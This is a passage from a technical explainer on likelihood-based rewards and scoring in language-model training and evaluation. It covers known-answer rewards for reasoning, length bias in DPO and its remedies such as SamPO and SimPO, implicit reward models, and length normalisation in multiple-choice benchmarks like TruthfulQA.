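| Probability | −1.286 | 470 |
| Mean token probability | −1.116 | 9 |
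| Log-likelihood | −1.112 | 9 |
| Average log-likelihood | −1.118 | 9 |
| JEPO | −1.110 | 34 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1.113 | 5 |

The lengths include formatting, which accounts for all 5 tokens in the last row. The probability reward changed almost nothing, as expected from the toy calculation. The other rewards improved the model's predictions, but they did so by training it to write the proof straight after the question, as supervised fine-tuning does. The same happened with Qwen and on Alpaca. On MATH and DeepScaleR, log-likelihood rewards also shortened the reasoning at first, but it then lengthened again.

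Kwiatkowski and colleagues looked for the cause of the shortening in the untrained Llama model. They generated 1,000 traces for each of 100 problems and compared each trace's length with the log-likelihood of the known answer after it. On NuminaProof, the correlation was slightly positive across all the problems pooled together, but clearly negative on average within a single problem. Because training compares traces within a problem, shorter reasoning earned higher rewards from the start. On MATH, the log-likelihood also fell with length, but the probability did not, which fits the finding that reasoning did not shorten early in training under the probability reward.

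They tried three remedies:

- **A stronger KL penalty** kept the reasoning long, but the known answers became less probable.
- **A penalty for short reasoning** charged the model for every token below a minimum of 100 to 500. It had the same drawback.
- **A warm start** dealt with the fact that a known proof was initially more probable straight after the question than after a trace. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to predict known proofs that followed its own traces. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the final result still only matched supervised fine-tuning.

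Two explanations remain open. The model may need more training than it got in these runs to learn which parts of a long trace are useful, although the penalty for short reasoning should then have helped more. Or the model may do some of its reasoning internally while it writes a long answer, which would make a separate trace less useful. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this with answers of intermediate length.

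### Results that favour reasoning on long answers

Tang and colleagues reached a different result with JEPO. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on proofs from the same source, and both predicted unseen proofs better than models given supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that these runs were about ten times as long as their own, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. The models were also larger. Reasoning may therefore help a model predict long answers only after much more computation. Both studies measured the likelihood of known proofs, so neither shows that a model learned to write more valid proofs.

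A second experiment by Tang and colleagues did measure correctness. They used about 22,000 maths questions, at least 40% of which had answers that a symbolic algebra program couldn't check, such as a whole inequality. A large language model graded the answers the program had not accepted. By this measure, JEPO did slightly better than reinforcement learning that used the program's checks as the reward, especially on the questions the program couldn't check. The best approach overall used the program's checks whenever at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO when none did.

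*NOVER* also reports gains over supervised fine-tuning on tasks with free-form answers. It counters the pressure towards short reasoning directly, by dividing the average log-likelihood by a number that grows with the length of the trace:

```
score  =  exp( −(log P) / (n · N) )        where N = 1 + log(number of reasoning tokens)
```

Lower scores are better. If the known answer has an average log-likelihood of −1.1, the score is 1.40 after 10 tokens of reasoning and 1.17 after 400, so longer reasoning gets the better score when the answer is equally probable. A second reward counteracts this by favouring reasoning traces that are both shorter and better than others in the group. *NOVER* ranks the traces by score instead of using the scores as rewards, so the scale of the log-likelihood has no effect.

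Across seven tasks that included story writing and translation, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 47.3% after this training, against 38.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage because it had only 272 to 4,070 examples per task, and it made the model worse on two of the seven. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used about 50,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

### Giving credit to parts of the reasoning

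Each of these rewards gives a whole trace a single score. *GeneralThinker* (May 2026) starts from the log-likelihood reward and adjusts the credit for each token. It compares the token's log-probability under the current model, with the known answer in the prompt, to its log-probability under the reference model, without the answer. Tokens that become relatively more probable with the answer in the prompt get more credit. The adjustment changes a token's advantage by at most 10%, so it never turns a reward into a penalty.

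The table shows average accuracy on seven maths and science tests and four general tests.

| Training | Maths and science | General |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Correct or wrong answer | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-likelihood | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Log-likelihood with token credit | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The log-likelihood reward beat the right-or-wrong reward on all four general tests, which accounts for most of the full method's advantage there. The gain from token credit in maths and science is less certain. More than half of it comes from AMC23, a 40-problem test on which the score rose by four problems, from 20% to 30%. Without limits on the adjustment, token credit lowered the general average to 34.3%. *GeneralThinker* notes that the method may reward tokens that merely hint at the answer or match its format.

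### Correct answers in other words

A known-answer reward scores one wording, and a correct answer may have many. The log-likelihood separates into two parts:

```
log P(known answer | trace)  =  log P(correct meaning | trace)
                                +  log P(this wording | correct meaning, trace)
```

If the model is equally likely to use the known answer's wording after every trace, that likelihood cancels when traces are compared, so an unusual wording does no harm to a log-likelihood reward. But when traces lead to different wordings, the reward can favor worse reasoning. Suppose the known answer is 8/5. One trace works in decimals and has a 90% chance of reaching the right value, but the model then writes it as 8/5 instead of 1.6 only 10% of the time, so the known answer has a probability of 0.09. Another trace works in fractions and makes a doubtful step, which leaves a 30%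 chance of reaching the right value and a 90% chance of then writing it as 8/5. The known answer now has a probability of 0.27, so a reward equal to that probability is three times as high for the worse reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues measured how much it matters in maths that VeriFree uses only one correct form of each answer. They used a trained model to collect other correct forms and gave VeriFree the whole set, which improved results only slightly. The effect could be larger for answers written in sentences, because maths answers have few forms and a model can learn which one the dataset uses. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that likelihood rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. It also warns that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders.

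The likelihood of a known answer can also fail to rise when a model improves. When Tang and colleagues trained a model with the algebra program's verdicts, its accuracy rose but the log-likelihood of the known answers did not, probably because the model was giving correct answers in other forms. Adding up the probabilities of all correct forms would solve this in principle, but Tang and colleagues note that listing them would take a lot of work, if it is possible at all. *DARL* (2026) builds on RLPR and aims to encourage more diverse answers.

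The log-likelihood of a long proof probably depends mostly on its wording. A trace that contains the key idea may make a few decisive tokens more probable, but hundreds of others depend on the author's style. This could be one reason the reasoning disappeared in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments, though they did not test this explanation.

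## The ratio of two models' likelihoods as a reward

A known-answer reward needs a correct answer, and most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. People can still say which of two responses they prefer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on these preferences. Its log-ratio reward compares the trained model's probability for a response with the reference model's. The reward therefore depends on how much more probable the response has become since the start of training, rather than on its probability alone.

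### From the optimal policy to a training loss

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on the preferences and then ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. DPO replaces both stages with one by using the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Solved for the reward, that formula reads r(y) = β log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. From there, Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reaches the DPO loss in two steps:

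1. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that a person prefers the chosen response at σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability.
2. Substituting the formula for the reward into this probability removes β log Z, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt.

Training then maximises the probability of the recorded preferences, with the model q in place of the optimum:

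```
loss  =  −log σ( β · R(chosen) − β · R(rejected) )      where R(y) = log( q(y) / p(y) )
```

With Z gone, the loss needs only probabilities that the two models can compute. The quantity β · R(y) is the implicit reward.

Roitman illustrates the loss with two explanations of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The chosen explanation compares the particles to a pair of magic coins, and the rejected one is a technical definition.

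| Response | Log-likelihood, trained model | Log-likelihood, reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic coins (chosen) | −15.3 | −16.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Definition (rejected) | −12.8 | −12.5 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

The trained model still gives the definition about 12 times the probability it gives the magic coins, so raw likelihood would rank the worse explanation first. The log-ratio ranks the better one first, but the difference in reward is only 0.11, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a person prefers the magic coins. Further training would widen the gap.

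### What dividing by the reference model removes

At the optimum, the log-ratio of a response is r(y)/β − log Z, so the reward is the only property of the response that affects it. In the toy model, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for good texts and 0 for the empty output, every good text has a log-ratio of about 0.001 and the empty output has one of about −10. If some of the good texts had 200 tokens instead of 12, their log-ratios would still be the same as the others', even though their log-likelihoods might be lower by a hundred.

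Dividing by the reference model's likelihood removes the two biases that make raw likelihood a poor measure of quality. A long response is not penalized for its length, because length lowers its likelihood under both models by almost the same factor. A response with one natural phrasing gains no advantage over a response with a million phrasings, because its high probability under both models cancels in the ratio. A copied source sentence likewise gains no advantage if the reference model already assigns it a high probability.

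All this assumes that the reward behind people's preferences does not depend on length and that training reaches the optimum. If either assumption fails, length can affect the log-ratio again.

### How length returns

Training usually shifts a model's probabilities a little at almost every token, including tokens that have nothing to do with quality. The effect on the log-ratio depends on which model wrote the text:

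```
average of R(y) over outputs y from the trained model q     =   KL(q ‖ p),  never negative
average of R(y) over outputs y from the reference model p   =  −KL(p ‖ q),  never positive
```

The first line also holds for each token. The average log-ratio over the next tokens that the trained model might draw is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. So each further token tends to add to the total on the trained model's own samples.

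Suppose the shift is 0.02 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). The log-ratio is then 2 for a 100-token response and 10 for a 500-token response. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and 1.0, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer response a 69% chance of being preferred, although the calculation doesn't take quality into account.

| Score | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | Response it favours |
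|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, at −0.7 per token | −70 | −350 | Short |
| Log-ratio, text from the trained model | 2 | 10 | Long |
| Log-ratio, text from the reference model | −2 | −10 | Short |

Unlike raw log-likelihood, the log-ratio can be biased in either direction. The formulas do not determine the direction for text that came from neither model, such as the responses in most preference datasets.

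In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward was more strongly correlated with length on the trained model's own responses than on responses like those in the training data, so a test on the dataset alone would understate the bias. Lu, Li and colleagues, in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), cite that paper as finding that DPO-trained models tend to write responses almost twice as long as those in the data.

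Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, measured the length bias on a model's own samples. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest implicit reward form a new training pair. The highest-scoring responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the lowest-scoring ones, whereas the length differences were nearly balanced in UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the first round of DPO. Part of the larger gap comes from comparing the extremes of several samples, which magnifies any correlation between reward and length, but the reward learned from this nearly balanced dataset still strongly favoured long responses.

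Roitman claims the opposite, that DPO's raw sum implicitly penalises verbosity because the model must give a high probability to every token of the chosen response. The log-likelihood does penalise length in this way, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood, which carries nearly the same penalty. Before training, the two models are identical, so every response has a log-ratio of zero, whatever its length. The claim also fits badly with a result from Lu and colleagues, who trained Tulu2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, with DPO on UltraFeedback and found that its average response grew from 262 to 372 tokens. The sum does penalise long responses when the trained model gives their tokens lower probabilities than the reference model does, but this is not usually the case for the trained model's own output.

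Wide beams can make a DPO-trained model's outputs too long, whereas in translation they tend to make outputs too short. *From r to Q\** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) found that wide beams made such a model's summaries far longer. Extra tokens can only lower an output's total log-likelihood, so a long output can have a higher total than a shorter one only if the model makes the end-of-sequence token improbable at the earlier stopping points. A search that ranks outputs by their average log-likelihood could also favour long ones.

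### Biased data and a biased objective

DPO can make responses longer for two reasons. The first is that the people or models that judged the pairs may have preferred longer responses. If so, the reward implied by their choices rises with length, and a perfectly trained model should reproduce that preference. GPT-4 graded the responses in UltraFeedback, and *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 269 tokens for chosen responses and 235 for rejected ones. Some of this difference may reflect real quality, since a fuller response is sometimes better.

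The second reason is the summed objective. Suppose an update raises the log-ratio by a small amount δ at every token of every response in the dataset, good or bad. The difference that DPO tries to widen then changes by

```
β · δ · (tokens in chosen response − tokens in rejected response)
```

When the chosen response is longer, the loss falls even though the update teaches the model nothing about which response is better. If the chosen response is shorter, a negative δ lowers the loss by making all of the text less probable. These effects roughly cancel at the start of training if the lengths balance out across the dataset. The summed objective therefore amplifies a length imbalance in the data.

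Lu and colleagues tested this by selecting two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In one set the chosen response was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B on each set with DPO and with their own method, SamPO. For each pair, SamPO counts the tokens in the shorter response, draws that many tokens at random from each response, and adds up only those tokens' log-ratios. If every token had a log-ratio of 0.02, a 500-token response and a 100-token response would both score 2 under SamPO, but 10 and 2 under DPO.

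The table shows the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and the score on one of them, IFEval, which checks whether responses obey explicit instructions. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 on the five tests and scored 37.2 on IFEval.

| Training pairs | Five-test average, DPO | Five-test average, SamPO | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
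| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 38.0 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 | 6.0 | 33.9 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 | 43.8 | 44.1 |

Training with DPO on the pairs with shorter chosen responses nearly destroyed the model's ability to follow instructions. SamPO caused no such collapse on the same pairs, so the data alone can't be the cause. An objective that rewards making all text less probable would explain the damage. But the model trained with SamPO on these pairs had an average score no better than the starting model's. On the pairs with longer chosen responses, SamPO had no advantage over DPO on these tests.

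Lu and colleagues argue instead that the bias arises because DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer, and these pairs then dominate the updates. This does not quite match DPO's gradient, which weights each pair by σ(−difference in reward), a value that shrinks as the difference grows. In the example with 500 and 100 tokens, the weight is 0.31 if the long response is chosen and 0.69 if the short one is. Longer responses may still have more influence overall because they contribute more tokens to each update.

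### Six ways to score a response

The remedies differ in where they correct for length. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in a response, C is the number of characters, and m is the number of tokens in the shorter response of the pair.

| Method | Score of a response |
|---|---|
| DPO | β · R(y) |
| Length-regularised DPO (Park and colleagues) | β · R(y) + α · T |
| SamPO | β · (sum of the log-ratios of m randomly drawn tokens) |
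| Length-normalised DPO | β · R(y) / T |
| SimPO | β · log q(y) / T, with a minimum lead for the chosen response |
| DICE, for ranking samples | β · R(y) − α · C |

The plus sign in length-regularised DPO follows from the derivation, even though the aim is shorter responses. If the training objective subtracts α for each token, the optimal policy has r(y) − αT in place of r(y), and solving for the reward gives β · R(y) + αT plus a constant. When the chosen response is longer than the rejected one, αT supplies part of its lead, so training has to raise its probability less. DICE has a minus sign because it applies the correction after training, when the log-ratio already contains the length bias.

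Chen and colleagues set α automatically by searching for the value that brings the average length gap between winners and losers closest to zero. With α at 0.023, the gap fell from 1,031 characters to −21. After further rounds of DPO on the new pairs, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 8.0 points for a model based on Zephyr and 9.4 for one based on Llama 3. These gains can't all be attributed to the length term, because DICE also mixes in some of the original preference data to keep the model from forgetting it. Aiming for a gap of zero assumes that better responses are not longer on average than worse ones, which will be wrong for requests that need detail.

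SimPO drops the reference model, which saves memory during training, and scores a response by its average log-likelihood per token. This is the same quantity that ranked 200 tokens of repetition first in the toy model. SimPO compares this average between two given responses instead of simply maximising it, so it only rewards the features that separate chosen responses from rejected ones. But without a reference model, nothing in the loss holds the trained model near its starting point.

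Lu and colleagues compared several of these methods on UltraFeedback. The table gives each method's average response length and length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Tulu2-13B, tokens | Win rate (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tokens | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| Length-regularised DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
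| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |

DPO lengthened Tulu's responses by 42% but left Llama's unchanged, probably because Llama's developers had already trained it on preferences. SamPO had the best win rate for both models, though it removed less than a third of the added length in Tulu's responses. Length-regularised DPO removed all of it, but its win rate was somewhat lower.

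SimPO's results varied most. It did nearly as well as SamPO on Llama, but on Tulu it fell below the untrained model and cut the score on GSM8K, a school maths test, from 40.6% to 29.6%. In a separate dialogue experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, SimPO's responses averaged only 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case it replied "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to provide some links. Lu and colleagues kept nearly all training settings the same for each of the larger models, which may have put SimPO at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for each method, and SimPO then reached a length-controlled win rate of 32.3% with a Llama 3 model, against 22.9% for DPO and 20.9% for length-regularised DPO.

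SamPO does not always shorten responses either. On summaries of Reddit posts, its outputs averaged 70 tokens, while DPO's averaged 54. GPT-4 preferred SamPO's summaries to the starting model's 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.0% for DPO's, but some of that advantage could come from the greater length of SamPO's summaries.

### Averaging the log-ratio

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. If an update raises the log-ratio equally at every token of both responses, the difference between their averages stays the same, so the update no longer lowers the loss.

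Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, applied this method to a one-billion-parameter maths model, using pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. They chose averaging to keep the training signal from favouring shorter or longer solutions. If the larger model's solutions differ systematically in length from the smaller one's, a summed score could separate the pairs partly by length. They set β to 5, far above the 0.1 typical for DPO, because averages are much smaller than sums. Even then, an average log-ratio of 0.02 gives a reward of only 0.1. This training was one short stage among many, so the model's high scores on competition maths are weak evidence about the effect of averaging.

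Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (September 2026) make a more direct comparison in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs rated for how strongly people preferred the chosen response. Their loss requires a larger lead, or margin, for stronger preferences. Some versions also divide by a learned scale, a number for each prompt that makes the loss more or less sensitive to errors. A separate reward model compared their models' responses with those of a DPO-trained model on 800 prompts. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over DPO.

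| Loss | Summed log-ratio | Averaged log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 54.8% | 56.6% |
| Margins and learned scale | 55.8% | 65.3% |

Averaging added 1.8 points by itself, which is within the margin of error, and 9.5 points in combination with the learned scale. This is probably because the program fits the scale to differences in log-ratio, which also reflect length when the log-ratios are summed. Khorasani and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two prompts that differ only in how much their response lengths vary, that fitting to sums gives the prompts different scales while fitting to averages gives them the same one.

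The best version's responses were 4% shorter than DPO's, so longer responses do not explain its win over DPO. It also beat SimPO, which scored 58.9% on the same prompts. All the results come from one training run per method. The learned scale requires training five extra models.

Huang and colleagues object to averaging. Their method, AttentionPO, multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight that reflects the token's importance. To get the weights, they ask the model which of the two responses is better and read off how strongly its attention mechanism links each token to the verdict. They then tried the same method with length normalisation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

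| Test | AttentionPO | With length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |
| AlpacaEval, raw win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the normalised objective maximises the average reward per token, whereas reinforcement learning originally aimed to maximise the reward of the whole response. This is a fair theoretical point, because the derivation of DPO gives a sum, and an average no longer corresponds exactly to the optimum under a KL penalty. The change in scale probably didn't cause the lower scores. They raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate, which is close to the 1.8 obtained by multiplying 0.005 by the typical response length of about 360 tokens.

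Normalisation improved the one score that adjusts for length and lowered three that do not. Shorter responses could also explain this pattern if the judging model favours longer ones. The experiment covers one model and one set of training data, so it shows that averaging can lower test scores but not that it makes responses worse.

Like GRPO's division by length, averaging also pushes harder on each token of a short response than on each token of a long one. Correcting for length can shift the training pressure onto another flaw. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty in reinforcement learning made a model overconfident.

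### The same meaning in different words

Even with a length correction, the log-ratio is not a good measure of a response's meaning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the log-ratio, an implicit reward model, with an explicit reward model, which scores a response from the network's hidden representation, a list of numbers that summarises the prompt and the response. Both kinds can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss, but earlier studies had found that implicit reward models tend to be worse at ranking new responses.

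Razin and colleagues disprove one proposed reason, that an implicit reward model must be able to write correct responses, which is often harder than recognising them. Training does raise the probability of good responses, but the model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin of δ without raising its total probability for correct responses by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). That factor is about 7 when δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1. If the reference model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct response, the trained model can rank responses perfectly even if its own chance of writing a correct one is only about seven in a billion.

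They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every network. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of valid and invalid routes. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward model did so 98.0% of the time. When used to generate routes, the implicit reward model produced no valid ones, even for the networks in its training data.

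Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too heavily on the exact tokens in a response. A small example shows how. Suppose the possible replies to a prompt are "Yes" (40%), "Sure" (30%), "No" (20%) and "Never" (10%), and people preferred "Yes" to "No". If the hidden representations stay fixed, one training step raises the model's raw score for "Yes" and lowers its raw score for "No" by the same amount. The scores for "Sure" and "Never" do not change, but the four probabilities must still add up to one. In relative units, the log-probabilities change as follows:

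| Reply | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Yes (chosen) | +0.8 |
| No (rejected) | −1.2 |
| Sure | −0.2 |
| Never | −0.2 |

Training an implicit reward model to prefer "Yes" lowers the reward of "Sure" by exactly as much as that of "Never", even though "Sure" means much the same as "Yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token replies and fixed representations, an implicit reward model stays at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, on replies that did not appear in training. An explicit reward model can do better because "Sure" and "Yes" may have similar hidden representations.

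On longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Training had made them prefer paraphrases of the rejected responses. The models' hidden representations could change during training, so the problem also occurs outside the conditions of the proof.

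The result was similar but milder on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on new responses from the same dataset, on paraphrases, and on French and Spanish translations. The explicit reward models were generally more accurate in all these tests, although rewording also lowered their accuracy.

The explicit reward models lost their advantage when the subject changed. On maths and programming questions, the implicit reward models trained on UltraFeedback did as well or better. The same happened when the researchers trained on maths and tested on general chat and code. The implicit models' weakness therefore mainly appears when familiar kinds of content are worded in unfamiliar ways, which is common in practice because most good responses can be phrased in many ways.

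## Length effects in tests scored by likelihood

Many tests of language models also depend on exact wording, because the model never writes an answer. The test supplies a question and several possible answers, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each one, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This method takes little compute and works on base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions.

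Scoring by likelihood requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a set of higher-level maths questions, therefore ranks the options by likelihood for open models but has closed models write their answers.

Length matters most when the program scores the full text of each option. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cloze formulation if the model sees only the question. In the multiple-choice formulation, the model also sees all the options, each labelled with a letter, and the program scores only the letters, which are equally long.

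### Four rules and two winners

In this example, which uses invented log-probabilities, a question asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The options are a short false answer and a long true one.

| | "It causes arthritis." (false) | "It does not do you any harm." (true) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 4 | 8 | |
| Characters | 20 | 28 | |
| Sum of log-probabilities | −6.0 | −10.0 | False |
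| Average per token | −1.50 | −1.25 | True |
| Average per character | −0.30 | −0.36 | False |
| Sum without the question | −9.0 | −15.0 | |
| Difference between the two sums | +3.0 | +5.0 | True |

The sum of an option's token log-probabilities usually leaves out the end-of-sequence token, so it measures how likely the model's output is to begin with that option. Longer options still tend to score lower.

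The average per token depends on how a model splits words. If another model gave both sentences the same total probability but split "arthritis" into three tokens, the false option would have six tokens and an average of −1.0, so it would win. EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* gives this as the reason the group's widely used evaluation library does not report the per-token score. The library reports the sum as "acc" and the average per byte (one character in plain English text) as "acc_norm".

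The last rule takes the option's log-likelihood after the question and subtracts its log-likelihood after a neutral prompt, such as the word "Answer:" alone. The difference is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and it measures how much the question raises the option's probability. Here the question makes the false option about 20 times as probable and the true one about 148 times as probable. The rule works like the log-ratio reward, where the reference is the same model without the question. It addresses the problem that answer options influence a model's choice more than the question does, which *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) describes.

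### Surface form competition

A correct option can lose because of surface form competition as well as length. Surface form competition is the splitting of probability among different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water. The options include "whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. This leaves little for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can win even though most of the probability is on the right idea.

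In another example, the model has to complete "The bar closed because". The ending "it was 3 AM" had a log-likelihood of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" had one of about −20, making it about 55 times less probable. Holtzman and colleagues then measured the log-likelihood of "the bar closed" after each reason. It was about −12 in both cases, because the scored text was the same.

They reversed all of COPA, a test of causes and effects, in this way and concluded that competition was the main reason sums and averages did worse than PMI. Their GPT-3 results support this only weakly. PMI beat the sum by 1.2 to 6.0 points across four model sizes, but reversing the questions, which removes the competition, gained at most 1.0 point over the sum and lost 1.6 points with the largest model. The reversed questions sounded less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

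*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition among wordings also can't change which option wins if all unlisted texts together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If those options have 60% and 25%, the remaining 15% could not close the 35-point gap, even if all of it belonged to other wordings of the second option.

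No rule was best everywhere. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 model on three tests:

| Test | Sum | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that HellaSwag's wrong endings are often strange in themselves, so subtracting an option's own probability from its score discards useful evidence. Many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, which have a high probability even without the question.

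### How normalisation over-corrects

Newer models have the same problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, had models sort texts into categories by scoring the category names. On Yahoo questions divided evenly among topics, Llama 3.1 8B chose the one-token names "Health" and "Sports" far too often when names were scored by plain probability. With per-token averaging, it chose "Business & Finance" too often instead, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the average. The repeated text in the toy model gained from averaging for the same reason.

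They also tried dividing each name's probability by its probability after content-free inputs such as "N/A". The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1, averaged over eight datasets. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally. The model saw five solved examples each time.

| Score for each category name | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Plain probability | 54.2 |
| Average per token | 54.7 |
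| Plain probability divided by baseline | 15.4 |
| Average per token, divided by baseline | 63.5 |

The third row uses almost the same formula as PMI, which did best in most of Holtzman and colleagues' tests. It failed here because long names had such low baseline probabilities that dividing by them gave long names the highest scores regardless of the text. Averaging first prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer. In the knuckle example, the false option still scores higher after the PMI scores are divided by the number of tokens, at +0.75 compared with +0.63 for the true one.

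*Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing an answer's summed log-probability by its length often over-corrects and favours longer answers. The paper proposes Bayesian accuracy, which makes an explicit assumption about how likely each answer length is and computes the probability of each option given that assumption. Across several benchmarks, this method showed less length bias than the sum or the length-normalised score, and it needs no extra runs of the model.

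Other results also show that the best rule varies:

- On HellaSwag, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores still correlated with option length after division by the number of bytes.
- *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, reports that where option lengths differed slightly, most models unexpectedly scored lower with the per-byte average than with the sum.
- *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that per-character averages often beat per-token ones on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but not for every kind of training.
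- The developers of another evaluation library added per-token averages and PMI. According to lighteval's *Probability Metric + New Normalization*, per-token averages worked better than the existing normalised score in most non-English languages.

These choices can affect which model looks best. Qian and colleagues tested six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data, using two reasonable test setups. The two setups ranked the models in largely opposite orders (a rank correlation of −0.6), and the model that came first under one came last under the other. One setup used sums and the other per-character averages, but they also differed in question format, in the measure of success and in how they combined the tasks, so the reversal can't be attributed to normalisation alone.

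Qian and colleagues count both normalisation and question format among the high-impact choices. They judged each setup by how steadily its scores rose during training, how clearly the scores differed from chance, and how consistently they ranked models. When they changed one choice at a time, the best normalisation rule won less consistently than the best question format. For models with 2 billion parameters, per-character averaging won 55% of its comparisons with the other two rules, while the cloze formulation won 76% against other question formats. These win rates reflect how informative a score is during training, not whether it picks out the most capable model.

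### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The original version (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) had 817 questions, each with a set of true and a set of false reference answers. Models mainly had to write their own answers, which people then judged. In an additional multiple-choice task, a program scored each reference answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

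Researchers now use two main scores for this task, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) defines as follows. MC1 is the share of questions where the single true option has the highest log-probability. MC2 adds up probabilities:

```
MC2 for a question  =  total probability of true answers
                       / total probability of true and false answers
```

Both use the plain sequence probability, so short answers have an advantage. MC2 also depends on which wordings the reference list includes. With only the two knuckle answers, MC2 is 1.8%. If the list also had the true answer "Nothing happens." with a log-likelihood of −5, MC2 would rise to 73% with no change to the model. Adding up the probabilities of several wordings reduces surface form competition, but only for the wordings on the list.

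Papers that report MC2 may not all compute it the same way. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) describes it as the share of questions where the true answers have more total probability than the false ones. A question with 51% of the probability on true answers would then count as 100% instead of 51%.

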